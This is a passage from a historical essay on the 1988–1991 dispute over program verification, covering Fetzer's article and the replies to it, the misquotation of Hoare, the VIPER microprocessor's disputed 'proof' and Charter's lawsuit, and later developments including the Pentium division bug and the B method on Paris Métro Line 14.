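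The best evidence for the ten's charge of misrepresentation was Good's 1985 chapter, which their letter recommended and Charlie Martin quoted in his exchange with Fetzer. Good listed several ways a verified program might still surprise its users. The specification might describe the wrong behaviour or omit some of it, somebody might have assumed a false lemma, or the verification tools, the compiler or the hardware might malfunction. He concluded that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

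### Fetzer's answer and the editor's

Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared their letter to killing the messenger. He replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, whom he had cited, held the idea of conclusive verification even if they had not used those words. He denied having concluded that verification was useless, and argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance.

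He conceded that his sentence about assembly language "may be literally false". He had been thinking of cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, and he suggested that the ten ride along to verify the new programs as they appeared. A program created during a flight is hard to verify in advance, but the difficulty has nothing to do with assembly language. Verifiers could instead try to prove that the program doing the rewriting always produces correct code, as they do with a compiler.

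Peter Denning, the editor in chief, defended his staff in the same issue. The executive editor, Jim Maurer, could have sent Fetzer's manuscript to John Rushby, who edited the section on dependable computing, or to Rob Kling, who handled social aspects. He chose Kling because Fetzer presented the article as philosophy and it dealt with social processes. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists, and together they took Fetzer through four rounds of revision. Denning considered this more rigorous than the association's rules required.

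Four rounds of review show that the editors took care, but the ten had complained that the article showed ignorance of the field. Denning did not say whether any of the four reviewers worked on verification, and the sentence about assembly language got past all of them. Martin wrote in Stevenson's discussion that suitable reviewers would have noticed that Fetzer did not know the literature.

Denning also announced that Rushby was organising a special section on program verification, which would present the field's best work in a form every reader could understand. "Fetzer's article stimulated this!", he wrote. The section probably never appeared. Rapaport's reading list on the dispute, *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), gives page numbers for even the minor letters in *Communications* but has no entry for such a section. Fetzer did not cite one either in his summary of the debate, *Philosophical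 aspects of program verification* (1991). Neither source is a complete index of the magazine, so they don't prove that the section never ran. The *Journal of Automated Reasoning* did publish a special issue on system verification, edited by J Strother Moore, but that journal was for specialists.

### How far a gate is from its model

*Communications* printed five more letters on Fetzer's article in March, three in April and four in July. Barwise, who quotes the most substantial replies, says one writer thought Fetzer had not gone nearly far enough. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young wrote the reply that addressed Fetzer's argument most directly.

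They started from the smallest parts of a computer. An AND gate is a circuit with two inputs whose output is on only when both inputs are on. Its mathematical counterpart is a function that gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Verifiers can try to connect a program to its machine instructions, the instructions to the design of the processor, and that design to its gates, with a proof at each step. If they succeed, the only physical premise left is that the gates behave like the functions.

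Bevier, Smith and Young admitted that physical gates do not always compute their logical functions, but they thought the gap was small enough to make Fetzer's objections "inconsequential". They argued that anyone who denied all connection between a gate and its function would also have to deny that mathematics can usefully describe anything physical. They regarded verification as a physical science whose purpose was to let people make "highly accurate predictions" about programs running on computers.

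The reduction to gates is valuable because engineers can test gates in bulk and already know them well. But a small gap at each gate can add up. Suppose a chip has a million gates, each with one chance in a billion of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chip will fail on about one day in a thousand, or roughly once every three years. That rate may be acceptable for a word processor but far too high for an aircraft. The function also leaves out time. A real gate takes a moment to switch, so a circuit that reads its output too early can get the wrong value even though nothing is broken. Whether the gap is inconsequential therefore depends on the machine and its job, and the letter's general argument about physical science cannot settle it.

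Fetzer replied with his distinction between absolute and relative verification. At a public debate in February 1990, he quoted Bevier's remark that the key to his group's method was "formally-defined abstract machines" and objected that somebody still had to show that these machines matched the real ones. Bevier and his colleagues had never denied this, but they thought the match was good enough to rely on, and Fetzer offered no evidence that it was poor.

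Barwise noticed that the defenders of verification had changed their argument. Hoare had called programming an exact science and relied on deduction, but the letter-writers defended verification as an empirical science that makes predictions. Barwise thought they had given up something important too quickly, because a theorem about a model of a computer is still a theorem, and only the step from the model to the machine is empirical.

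### Overselling

Because so many letters had arrived, the editor invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute in perspective. Their article, *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, appeared in April 1989. They argued that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused the reasons something is true with the reasons people have for believing it.

Hoare's division program can illustrate the distinction. A full explanation of why a laptop running it answered 3 remainder 2 would describe what happened in the laptop's circuits. A proof, some tests and the manufacturer's record are reasons to trust the laptop to give the same answer tomorrow. Dobson and Randell regarded proofs as this second sort of reason, "merely evidential" and not explanatory. They wrote that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly could be falsified but never proved,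 and that a proof of correctness showed that certain kinds of error were impossible.

This does little to weaken Fetzer's argument, since he also thought that a proof gives only inconclusive evidence about a physical machine. If he made a mistake, it was about what verifiers claimed. "Merely evidential" also understates the value of the proofs. The loop invariant explains why the text of the division program leads to the right quotient, which no number of test runs would explain.

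On overselling, Ladkin mentions Dobson and Randell's anecdote about a teacher who had suggested that programs built by a method meant to make them correct from the start did not need testing. Dobson and Randell also cited Avra Cohn's study of VIPER, a microprocessor that its designers had partly verified. Ladkin thought in 2019 that people who build dependable software had since come to take much of the article's message seriously.

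Fetzer treated Dobson and Randell as allies. In his exchange with Martin, he told Martin to reread Dobson and Randell's article because it described the gap between the field's public image and its researchers' private beliefs. He added that the more modest views verifiers were now putting forward had "not been much in evidence until this debate arose". Good's chapter shows that such views had been in print since at least 1985, although a manager buying a verified system was unlikely to have read it.

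### Barwise's two kinds of correctness

Jon Barwise, a logician, brought the dispute to mathematicians in September 1989, in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He thought much of the confusion came from what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models. Mathematicians naturally treat the two as the same while looking for a proof, he wrote, because knowledge of the real thing suggests what to try. Once the proof is finished, they have to remember that the two are different. Barwise thought that verifiers sometimes forgot the difference between a computer and the model of it.

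He also separated two questions that the phrase "proved correct" combines. A program is correct if a machine running it carries out the intended algorithm, while a computer system is correct if the machine does the job people wanted done where they use it. Barwise wrote that someone who starts with the algorithm and asks only whether the machine follows it "begs at least half the question". For example, the buyer with 17 eggs and boxes that hold 5 needs 4 boxes, but the division program correctly answers 3.

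Barwise argued that to prove a whole system correct, a verifier would need reliable models of the computer and of its surroundings, including the people who use it. He drew on Brian Cantwell Smith's argument about missile warnings but paid more attention to users. A model of a user might have to cover what she believes about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He added that many of the faults people find in finished programs come from using them in situations their designers had not foreseen, not from programming errors. He expected the trouble to be worst in air traffic control and missile defence, where there might be no chance to correct the model afterwards.

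Barwise was more optimistic about the proofs themselves. He answered De Millo, Lipton and Perlis by pointing out that newer programming languages helped people divide a program into parts they could verify, that programmers could write with a proof in mind, and that automated checkers might reject bad proofs. In his limited experience, the proofs seldom needed much ingenuity, and if one did, "there is something suspicious about the program". By that test, W. D. Maurer's colleague should have rewritten his sorting program instead of puzzling over why it always halted. This is sensible advice for anyone free to change the program, but it does not help a verifier who has to work with old code.

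He was also wary of formal specifications because people often make mistakes when they translate an English description into logical notation. He recommended first describing an algorithm in the ordinary language of mathematicians. But a proof checker cannot process that language, so anyone who wants a machine-checked proof must still translate the description into logical notation and then compare the two versions.

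Fetzer later praised most of Barwise's article but defended himself against a charge Barwise had not made, that he confused a program's text with the code that a machine executes. Barwise had written that Fetzer explicitly said he was discussing the physical program.

### What a program says and what it brings about

John McCarthy was drafting his own comments on the dispute in the same month. He proposed two kinds of specification, illocutionary and perlocutionary, borrowing the names from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. In Austin's terms, commanding someone to do something is an illocutionary act, which depends on what the speaker says, while getting him to do it is a perlocutionary act, which depends on the effect of the words.

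McCarthy calls a specification illocutionary if it relates a program's inputs to its outputs and internal data. For his airport landing controller, such a specification might require the program not to clear an aircraft to land until it has a report that the previous aircraft has left the runway. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely. Mathematics alone can show that the program meets its illocutionary specification, but showing that it meets the perlocutionary one also requires a theory of pilots, aircraft and equipment.

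McCarthy suggested writing both specifications and proving that, given such a theory, a program that meets the illocutionary one also meets the perlocutionary one. He did not work out the proof, but a simple version for one runway is easy to construct. Suppose aircraft A is still on the runway when aircraft B, the next in line, lands.

| Step in the argument | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| B landed, so the program had cleared B. | Every aircraft uses the system, and pilots land only when the program clears them. |
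| The program had cleared B, so it had a report that A was off the runway. | The program meets its illocutionary specification. |
| It had that report, so A had left the runway. | The sensors are accurate. |
| A had left, so A was not there when B landed. | Aircraft do not turn back onto the runway. |

The last line contradicts the supposition, so A cannot have been there. Program verification justifies only one of the four steps. The others depend on claims about pilots, sensors and aircraft, which an air traffic controller could judge without reading any code. If a pilot acts on a clearance meant for someone else, the conclusion may be false even though the program meets its specification.

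McCarthy thought that any discussion of programs that interact with the world was "doomed to confusion" without a distinction of this kind. His proposal resembles Barwise's, but he was more hopeful about theories of human behaviour. It also fits Fetzer's position quite well, since every row about the world is a premise that experience could overturn.

Another sentence in the draft supports Fetzer more directly. The ten had complained that Fetzer was attacking a position nobody held, but six months later McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that the goal of verification "is to eliminate testing the program on cases", and to have programmers debug a proof that a computer can check. He did not promise certainty, and went on to list ways a verified program might still fail, from a broken machine to a mistaken specification.

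McCarthy was impatient with both controversies, which he called "flaps". He thought that Fetzer, like De Millo, Lipton and Perlis before him, had ignored the verification literature and argued from general philosophical or sociological considerations. He considered it a matter of editorial taste whether the magazine should have printed Fetzer's article without asking him to consider at least one current textbook. He compared the article to one arguing, 30 years after the Wright brothers' flight, that aeroplanes were basically toys because they still could not cross the Atlantic. He wrote that such an article would not have advanced aviation, but "the resulting controversy would have been entertaining".

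### The words missing from Hoare

Much of the dispute concerned what Hoare had claimed. In February 1990 the *Notices* printed a letter from Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, showing that two of the participants had misquoted Hoare. Dudley had checked the 1969 sentence saying that people can in principle find out from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. Hoare had written "executing it in any given environment", and Barwise had left out the last four words without marking the omission.

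Barwise admitted that he had copied the sentence from Fetzer's article without looking up the original. Fetzer told him that earlier versions of the article had contained an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared. Both men treated the sentence as a statement of what verifiers believed, yet the article went through four rounds of revision and the sentence was still missing a phrase.

Barwise argued that the omission did not matter much, because "environment" is ambiguous. If it means the physical surroundings of a real machine, Fetzer's argument still applies. If it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, the proofs are possible but only as useful as the description is accurate. Barwise was right that the phrase does not settle the question, but omitting it makes Hoare sound more extreme.

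Dudley also made a more damaging discovery about Hoare's 1986 statements that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, which Fetzer and Barwise had both used. After a "However" in capital letters, Hoare had gone on to call these "general philosophical and moral principles" and to say that "all the actual evidence is against them". He wrote that nothing was as he had described it, "neither computers nor programs nor programming languages nor even programmers". In the full passage, Hoare sets out an ideal for programmers and admits how far they were from it. Dudley added that Fetzer had elsewhere summarised Hoare fairly, as someone who wanted programming to become more like mathematics.

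After Dudley's letter, Fetzer could no longer use those statements as evidence that Hoare believed real computers were infallible. He could still cite Hoare's remark, which Martin had called folly, that tests are unnecessary once someone has proved a program correct.

Dudley also regretted that the philosophical quarrel had obscured a mathematical difficulty: computers round their results. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The order of addition changes the answer, and neither answer is exact. A specification that requires only the value of a polynomial therefore does not determine what the program should print. Verifiers have to decide how much error to allow and prove that the program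 stays within that limit.

### Once the insults are removed

By early 1990 Fetzer and Martin were trading insults on the internet. Fetzer, posting under the name Philosophy Dept, mocked Martin's spelling and told him to "quit bitching". The next day another reader asked them both to stand in opposite corners, and Fetzer tried to make something useful of the quarrel. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he set out eight positions and his opinion of each.

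| Position | Fetzer's opinion |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs can give an absolute guarantee of a program's performance. | False |
| They can give only relative, inconclusive evidence about it. | True |
| They should be the only method of assessing reliability. | False |
| They should be the principal method. | False |
| They should be one method among several. | True |
| Verification always requires a formal proof. | False |
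| It always requires at least a sketch of a proof. | Open to debate |
| It always requires deductive reasoning. | True |

Martin replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". At the debate that February, according to Fetzer, two of the letter's ten signers, Mark Ardis and David Gries, had disavowed the claim that verification should be the principal method of assessing software's reliability at every stage. Martin thought the claim was badly phrased, but he agreed that nobody could support it.

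Fetzer and Martin also agreed that the need for testing grows with the harm a mistake can do. Fetzer was willing to rely on proof alone for a Nintendo game, but not for radiation therapy. Martin doubted that proof was enough even for the game, because a proof cannot show whether people will enjoy playing it. Colburn similarly argued in *Program verification, defeasible reasoning, and two views of computer science* (1991) that further evidence could overturn a conclusion about a running program, whether tests or proofs support it.

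They still disagreed about whether any of this was new. Martin wrote that Fetzer's point was as widely known as the fact that ice melts. He was right about specialists, but Levy's use of the article and McCarthy's description of the goal suggest that the limits of verification were less clear outside the textbooks.

Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, rejected the framework itself. He objected to calling proofs inconclusive, because a proof does let people conclude that a program has no "dumb coding errors". He also thought that verification makes software more reliable without measuring how reliable it is, so it could not be a method of assessment. To show what a proof can do, he cited a radiation machine that had killed patients by emitting too much power, supposedly after an operator entered the wrong number. Johnson would have put a check in the one routine that turned on the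 beam, so that its power never exceeded a fixed limit. After testing the routine's low-level parts, he wrote, he would have known that the program could never command a fatal dose.

Nancy Leveson, another of the ten, replied that Johnson had the facts wrong. She had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25. She said the operator's screen was poorly designed, but errors in the code had caused the accidents, and she knew of two so far. According to her, the machine had released the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. If so, the program could have obeyed Johnson's limit in every treatment and still have injured people, because his specification did not mention the filter.

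## The VIPER processor and the meaning of "proved", 1987 to 1991

In December 1987, nine months before Fetzer's article appeared, the British company Charter Technologies was advertising a microprocessor with a proof of correctness. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, had designed the chip, named VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), for equipment whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactors. The proof was still unfinished when Charter advertised the chip, and by 1991 the company was suing the Ministry.

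### A chip simple enough to prove

The project grew out of work on software. By early 1983 John Cullyer and his colleagues at RSRE had used their analysis tools on real military programs and "got quite a shock", Cullyer told *Electronic Engineering Times*, in an article excerpted in the *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1988). Some of the faults lay in the processors, one of which calculated −1 × −1 as −1. In *Hardware integrity*, Cullyer also complained that manufacturers documented their chips imprecisely and changed the designs while the chips were on sale.

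RSRE's remedy was to keep VIPER simple. It had no instructions for multiplication or division, and no interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to another task at an unpredictable moment. Kershaw (1987) explained in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that the processor stops and signals an error if a signed addition gives a result too large for 32 bits. Adding 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, which produced a negative number in Java's binary search, would have halted VIPER. Kershaw thought stopping was usually the safest response, because a backup could take over, whereas a wrong number might corrupt the rest of the system.

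A later version, VIPER 1A, could work in pairs, with one chip checking the other's output and both stopping if they disagreed. This protected against a chip breaking, but not against a design fault that both chips shared. The designers wanted a proof to rule out such faults. They were therefore already treating design mistakes as a separate problem from the physical breakdowns that Fetzer would emphasise.

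### Four descriptions of one processor

RSRE planned to describe VIPER at four levels, each more detailed than the one above, and to prove that neighbouring levels agreed. An instruction that adds a number from memory to the register A, one of the processor's few storage places, looks different at each level:

- At the top level, the addition is a single step. A takes the value of the sum, and the program counter, which holds the position of the next instruction, goes up by 1.
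- In the major-state machine, it is a sequence of events. The processor fetches the instruction, reads the memory and does the arithmetic.
- In the block model, signals pass between units such as the instruction decoder, the memory and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), in time with a clock.
- At the gate level, the design consists of a few thousand simple logic circuits.

The top level served as the specification. The chip manufacturers produced the gate-level designs in their own commercial design languages. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review commissioned by NASA, traced what had happened to each link.

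| Link | Who worked on it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | Cullyer, by hand, 1986; Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, with the HOL theorem prover, 1987 | Cohn's machine-checked proof is complete; Cullyer's proof was wrong |
| Major-state machine and block model | Cohn considered it | Abandoned for technical reasons |
| Top level and block model, directly | Cohn, with HOL, 1988 | Unfinished |
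| Block model and gates | Clive Pygott of RSRE, by simulation | No formal proof |

With HOL, a person plans the proof and the program carries out every step by fixed rules. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) describes the proof for the top two levels, which took six months and more than a million steps. The work showed that Cullyer had "proved" something false. In the major-state machine as RSRE had written it, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Cullyer's hand proof had missed this error, which is a good argument for checking such proofs by machine.

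But Cohn's proof did not cover the arithmetic. Both levels contained the same expression for the ALU, so the proof in HOL did not depend on what that expression computed. If the expression had described subtraction where the designers wanted addition, the two levels would still have matched.

### Where the chain broke

The block model did deal with arithmetic, which made it much harder to verify. Cohn (1988), in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, worked on the proof linking the block model to the top level. RSRE had supplied the model partly as text and partly as a diagram, so she first had to turn it into formulas. She then used HOL to derive what the block model does for every type of instruction. She did not finish the last task, which was to prove that these results matched the top level. Resources were limited, HOL had no theory of bit strings, and some comparisons might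 have required an intimate knowledge of the design.

Addition shows what was missing. Both levels add two 32-bit words and keep the last 32 bits of the result, but the top level first lengthens each word by repeating its leftmost bit. In a four-bit version with the words 1011 and 0110, the block model's method adds 11 and 6 to get 17, which is 10001 in binary, and keeps the last four bits, 0001. The top level's method lengthens the words to 11011 and 00110, adds 27 and 6 to get 33, which is 100001, and also keeps 0001. The two methods always agree because the extra bit adds either 16 or nothing to each number, and adding 16 doesn't change the last four bits.

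A student could write out that argument, but nobody had proved it in HOL. For some other operations, the agreement was far less obvious. Cohn gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

Pygott used a method called intelligent exhaustion to link the block model to the gates. For example, a circuit whose output is on only when all of its 32 inputs are on has more than four billion possible input patterns, but 33 tests are enough to check it. In one test, every input is on. In each of the others, a different input is off and the simulator treats the rest as unknown. If the output is still off, it is off for every pattern with that input off.

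According to Pygott, the method found errors in early designs "that would have been virtually impossible to find by simulation" of the usual kind. However, RSRE never proved that its 6,000 or so patterns covered every case. The method also works badly for addition, because almost any input can affect the result. Checking the final carry takes roughly 2^(n+2) patterns for n-bit numbers, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. Pygott therefore checked the ALU in four-bit slices, and RSRE relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the circuits that joined the slices.

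The chain also had a gap in the middle. Pygott compared the gates with a block model written in ELLA, a language for simulating hardware, while Cohn worked from a version that RSRE had translated by hand into a logical language. Even if both had finished, nobody could have proved that their block models were the same.

### What buyers were told

Charter's advertising claimed "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. A consultancy that had helped design VIPER 1A wrote more precisely that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform". RSRE's staff made similar claims. Its director, Nigel Hughes, called VIPER the first commercially available microprocessor with "a proven correct design". Kershaw wrote in *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (1989) that "a complete chain of proof exists" between the gate-level designs and the specification. Cohn had delivered her unfinished block-model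 work to RSRE in May 1988.

In 1987, a year before Fetzer's article, Kershaw wrote that mathematical proof "is not meaningful for a physical object" that may wear out or be damaged. In the next paragraph he wrote that formal techniques had shown that VIPER's design implied its top-level specification. That second claim, which concerned only descriptions on paper, was mistaken. Someone could accept Fetzer's argument about computers and still exaggerate what had been proved about a design.

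### Two models, neither of them the chip

Cohn had seen the advertisements and responded in June 1989 with *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*. Cohn argued that verification always relates two models, one meant to capture what the designers intended and the other to describe the device. Nobody can prove that either model is accurate, because the intention is in the designers' heads and people can only observe and measure the chip. Brian Cantwell Smith had written about the gap between a specification and the world, and Fetzer about the gap between a program and a machine. Cohn had examples of both gaps from a product already on sale.

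Cohn had found errors in both the top-level specification and the major-state machine, but the chips did not appear to have them. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents, and they were already making chips when she began work on the major-state machine. If mistakes in the models did not reach the chips, then correct models would not have shown that the chips were correct.

Cohn also made a mistake of her own, swapping the names of two lines when she turned the block diagram into formulas. HOL then derived plausible-looking results from the wrong circuit, and she noticed the mistake only later, during what she called an "unsystematic inspection". HOL could not have caught it because it was in the formulas she had given it. She suggested that designers should read the formal description of their own design, and that designers, verifiers and manufacturers should all use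 one language.

Cohn also wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to name the levels involved, the features left out and the assumptions made. For example, VIPER's top-level specification did not cover what happens when an operator resets the processor or when the memory fails to respond. Her analysis of the block model had to assume that neither occurred. By her rules, an honest version of Charter's advertisement in 1989 might have read: "A machine-checked proof shows that an intermediate description of VIPER agrees with its specification, apart from the arithmetic. The specification does not cover resets or memory failures."

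Cohn thought the advertising claim about "the chip" was perhaps only imprecise wording, but the claim about the gate-level design was more serious and, depending on what "proven" meant, "could be called a false claim". RSRE could hardly appeal to a looser meaning because, according to Cohn, its designers understood verification as she did, to mean complete formal proof in an explicit logic.

Cohn, who disclaimed any expertise in reliability, guessed that this abstract kind of correctness was still "a relatively minor contribution to the overall reliability of real systems". Staff training, communication and mechanical parts also mattered. She offered no measurements, but she had some grounds for the guess, because the VIPER models she had verified were only loosely connected to the product.

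### The review for NASA

Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt worked for Computational Logic, the Texas company that also employed Donald Good, one of the ten who had written against Fetzer. They interviewed the VIPER team in April 1989 and had a draft ready that June. They concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They added that RSRE had verified it "in the traditional hardware engineering sense", by extensive simulation and informal checking, and had specified its behaviour more thoroughly than engineers usually did.

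Their company had its own processor design, the FM8502, and they compared VIPER with it throughout, always to VIPER's disadvantage, which is a reason for some caution. But Cohn had reached much the same conclusion, and Cullyer, who had since become a professor at Warwick University, indicated that he agreed with the draft. Cullyer (1989), in *Implementing high integrity systems*, also described the project's early proofs as informal. The comparison also showed that the methods of the time could supply the links VIPER lacked, at least for a processor designed with those methods in mind. Researchers had described the FM8502 in a single logic from its gates up to a programming language, and one theorem prover had checked all the proofs.

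Brock and Hunt also found a weakness in the specification that no further proof could have repaired. It described addition as an operation on strings of bits and never connected the strings to signed whole numbers. If a VIPER program added two integers a and b, the specification gave the bits of the result, but no way to prove that those bits stood for a + b, or that the processor would stop only when the sum was too large to represent. Hoare's proof of the division program depends on facts about whole numbers, so a programmer would have had to supply the missing connection before applying the proof to VIPER.

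Kershaw, by then the project's leader, wrote a foreword to the published review. He acknowledged that the proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic and reported that RSRE had replaced intelligent exhaustion with a better tool. In August 1989 the new tool confirmed the low-level design of VIPER 1A, except for the circuits that compare the two chips, which had too many inputs. He remained confident in the design, based on informal argument, simulation and tests. He also conceded Fetzer's point about physical devices, but Brock and Hunt had asked only for proofs relating one description to another.

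RSRE's later wording was more careful. In *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*, Pygott (1990) called the chain of proofs "an attempt" to show that implementations were correct. He added an appendix on the meaning of carry and overflow, but still left resets outside the formal specification.

### The customers and the courts

Teknis International Railroad Systems, of Adelaide, was using VIPER in an A$12 million system to control signals and crossings for the Australian National Railway Commission. In July 1990, *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening legal action against the Ministry and Charter for alleged misrepresentation. Windley (1990) passed on the article in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Teknis's business development manager said he was surprised at the "sudden rash of reports" about VIPER, 18 months after work had begun. Charter claimed it had not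 seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, a year after RSRE received them. Marconi, which made the chips, was still waiting for the Ministry to explain what anyone could guarantee about them.

Charter sued the Ministry in January 1991 for negligently misrepresenting the chip's capabilities and likely market. The company said it had wasted money and staff time because nobody had proved the design. The Ministry denied this and filed a defence. It also required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for the Ministry's legal costs, according to an article from *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

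Charter stopped trading on 2 May 1991 and dropped the case, with voluntary liquidation to follow on 4 June. Its managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed its losses on VIPER and the Ministry's refusal to extend or renew unrelated contracts. The case ended before a court ruled on what "proof" means. Even a trial might not have settled the question, since the judge would also have had to consider what the Ministry had told Charter and whether that had caused Charter's losses.

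The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) that the controversy revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". An abstract of one of his talks, published by Princeton University, mentions "the first litigation centering on the meaning of mathematical 'proof'", presumably Charter's lawsuit. People who wanted a formal proof certainly disagreed with people who were satisfied with careful argument and simulation. But even under a generous definition of proof, a "complete chain of proof" should not have had an unfinished link between the block model and the specification.

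### The Ministry's defence

The Ministry told *Computer Weekly* that the question was "a matter of interpretation of the words used", and that nothing was absolutely fail-safe. It made its fullest public defence in a written parliamentary answer on 23 May 1991 (Hansard, 1991). Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister, acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER could be called proved, but said this should not detract from the achievement. He said that VIPER was the first microchip designed to a formal mathematical specification, that the Ministry had verified it by the best methods available, and that no one had found an error in its design.

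Carlisle's points are good reasons to prefer VIPER to an ordinary chip, but they do not support the claim that had attracted Charter. The lack of known failures was also weak evidence, because the chip had seen little use. Marconi had no commercial orders for it in July 1990. In April 1988, another minister had expected VIPER to appear in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), but Carlisle now said the Ministry was not using it in any safety-critical computer system.

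The Ministry was also deciding how much proof to demand from its own suppliers as it prepared a standard, 00-55, for safety-critical software in defence equipment. In April 1989 a minister said that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be compulsory (Hansard, 1989). The Ministry issued an interim version on 5 April 1991, three months after Charter had sued it over the word "proved", and *The Independent* reported that the standard appeared to favour mathematically proven designs. Like the Orange Book, such a standard would give companies a commercial reason to call their products proved.

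## How the dispute faded in practice, 1990 to 2005

Like Charter's lawsuit over VIPER, the wider dispute ended without a winner. By 1990 Fetzer's opponents mostly accepted his point about physical machines, and proofs could be checked by software without the community of readers that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had asked for. The remaining question was the practical one of which faults were serious enough to justify the work of a proof. Chip makers and railway engineers could answer it for their own products without settling the philosophical dispute.

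### The Pentium division fault

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that his computer gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Two other computers with Intel's new Pentium processor gave the same wrong value, but his older machines did not. Ken Shirriff later traced the fault in the chip with a microscope and explained it in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

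Intel's earlier processors worked out a quotient one binary digit at a time. The Pentium worked in base four, which was twice as fast, and looked up each digit in a table. The digit did not have to be exactly right, because a later digit could be negative and correct it. In base ten, for example, someone dividing 147 by 5 might guess that 5 goes into 14 three times. Subtracting 15 leaves −1, and bringing down the 7 gives −10 + 7 = −3. Choosing −1 as the next digit adds 5 back and leaves 2, so the quotient is 30 − 1 = 29, with remainder 2.

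The Pentium's digits run from −2 to 2, so the digits after a given one can correct an error of at most two-thirds of a unit in that digit's place (2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …). The table has 2,048 entries, and Intel's engineers put 0 in those they thought the chip would never use. But the chip could reach five of these, which should have contained 2. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and attributed them to a mathematical mistake in defining the table.

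A proof could have exposed this mistake. The method depends on the loop invariant that the amount still to be divided, whether positive or negative, never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor in size. Anyone who tried to prove that every reachable entry preserves this invariant would have failed at those five. Fetzer's warning about physical machines does not apply, because the faulty Pentiums did exactly what Intel had designed them to do. Testing was a poor way to find the fault, since only about one in 9 billion values triggered it. Intel's testers did find it in May 1994, but the chip had been on sale since the previous year.

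Intel considered the fault trivial and quietly corrected the design. It estimated that a user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years, whereas IBM estimated once every 24 days and stopped selling Pentium computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. Even by Intel's estimate, a million users would together encounter about 37 errors a year. On 19 December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

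Intel repaired the table by filling in all the unused entries instead of only the five that mattered. The engineers no longer had to know exactly which entries the chip could reach, and the change reduced the table's circuitry from 112 rows to 74.

After the recall, people at chip companies who wanted money for verification could cite how much one missed design fault had cost. Intel went on to use theorem provers for division. In *Theorem Proving for Verification*, a lecture about methods he used at Intel, Harrison (2008) described verifying new division algorithms based on a published paper. While formalising one of the paper's theorems, he and his colleagues noticed that a weaker assumption was enough, which let them design significantly more efficient algorithms. A company that verifies its own designs can also profit from the work without advertising a proof, so it avoids the trouble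 VIPER had over the word "proved".

### Searching every state

Harrison concluded that the most successful methods in industry had been highly automated and had used fairly simple logics. One of these is model checking, in which a program tests whether a required property holds in every state that a finite design can reach. If the property fails, the model checker can print the steps that led to the failure. On a machine with four-bit numbers, for example, Hoare's division program has only 256 possible pairs of inputs, so a model checker could follow every run. When the divisor is 0, the quotient would count up to 15, wrap round to 0 and return the program to an earlier state, which reveals the endless loop. A deductive proof can use a loop invariant that covers whole numbers of every size, but somebody has to think of the invariant. Model checking doesn't need one, but each extra bit of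 memory can double the number of states to search. Harrison gave the example of a protocol that keeps N memory caches consistent. If the protocol is complicated, a search might be practical only up to N = 3, while a proof might work for any N.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had ruled out fully automatic verification. They were right about very expressive logics, in which no program can decide every formula. Engineers avoided this limit by asking simpler questions that a program could decide. Engineers also had little need for a social process for reviewing proofs, because they could replay a reported failure on a simulator without reading a proof.

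However, simple logics were not enough for floating-point arithmetic, which the Pentium and other processors use for fractions. The floating-point standard requires the result to be the representable number closest to the exact answer. Harrison wanted to state that requirement in terms of real numbers, as the standard does, so he needed a richer logic and a person to guide the proof.

### The driverless line in Paris

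In 1979 De Millo and colleagues used the payroll of the French national railway as an example of a program with an unmanageable specification. French engineers later had more success with software for driving trains. They used the B method for the safety-critical software of Line 14 of the Paris Métro (also called Météor), which opened without drivers in 1998. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented the project as a successful large-scale use of B.

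A developer using B starts with an abstract model of what the software must do, then refines it in steps until a tool can translate it into an ordinary programming language, in this case Ada. The tool also produces proof obligations, which are formulas that a person or program must prove before a step counts as correct. A simple obligation might be that if no section of track holds two trains before an operation, none does afterwards.

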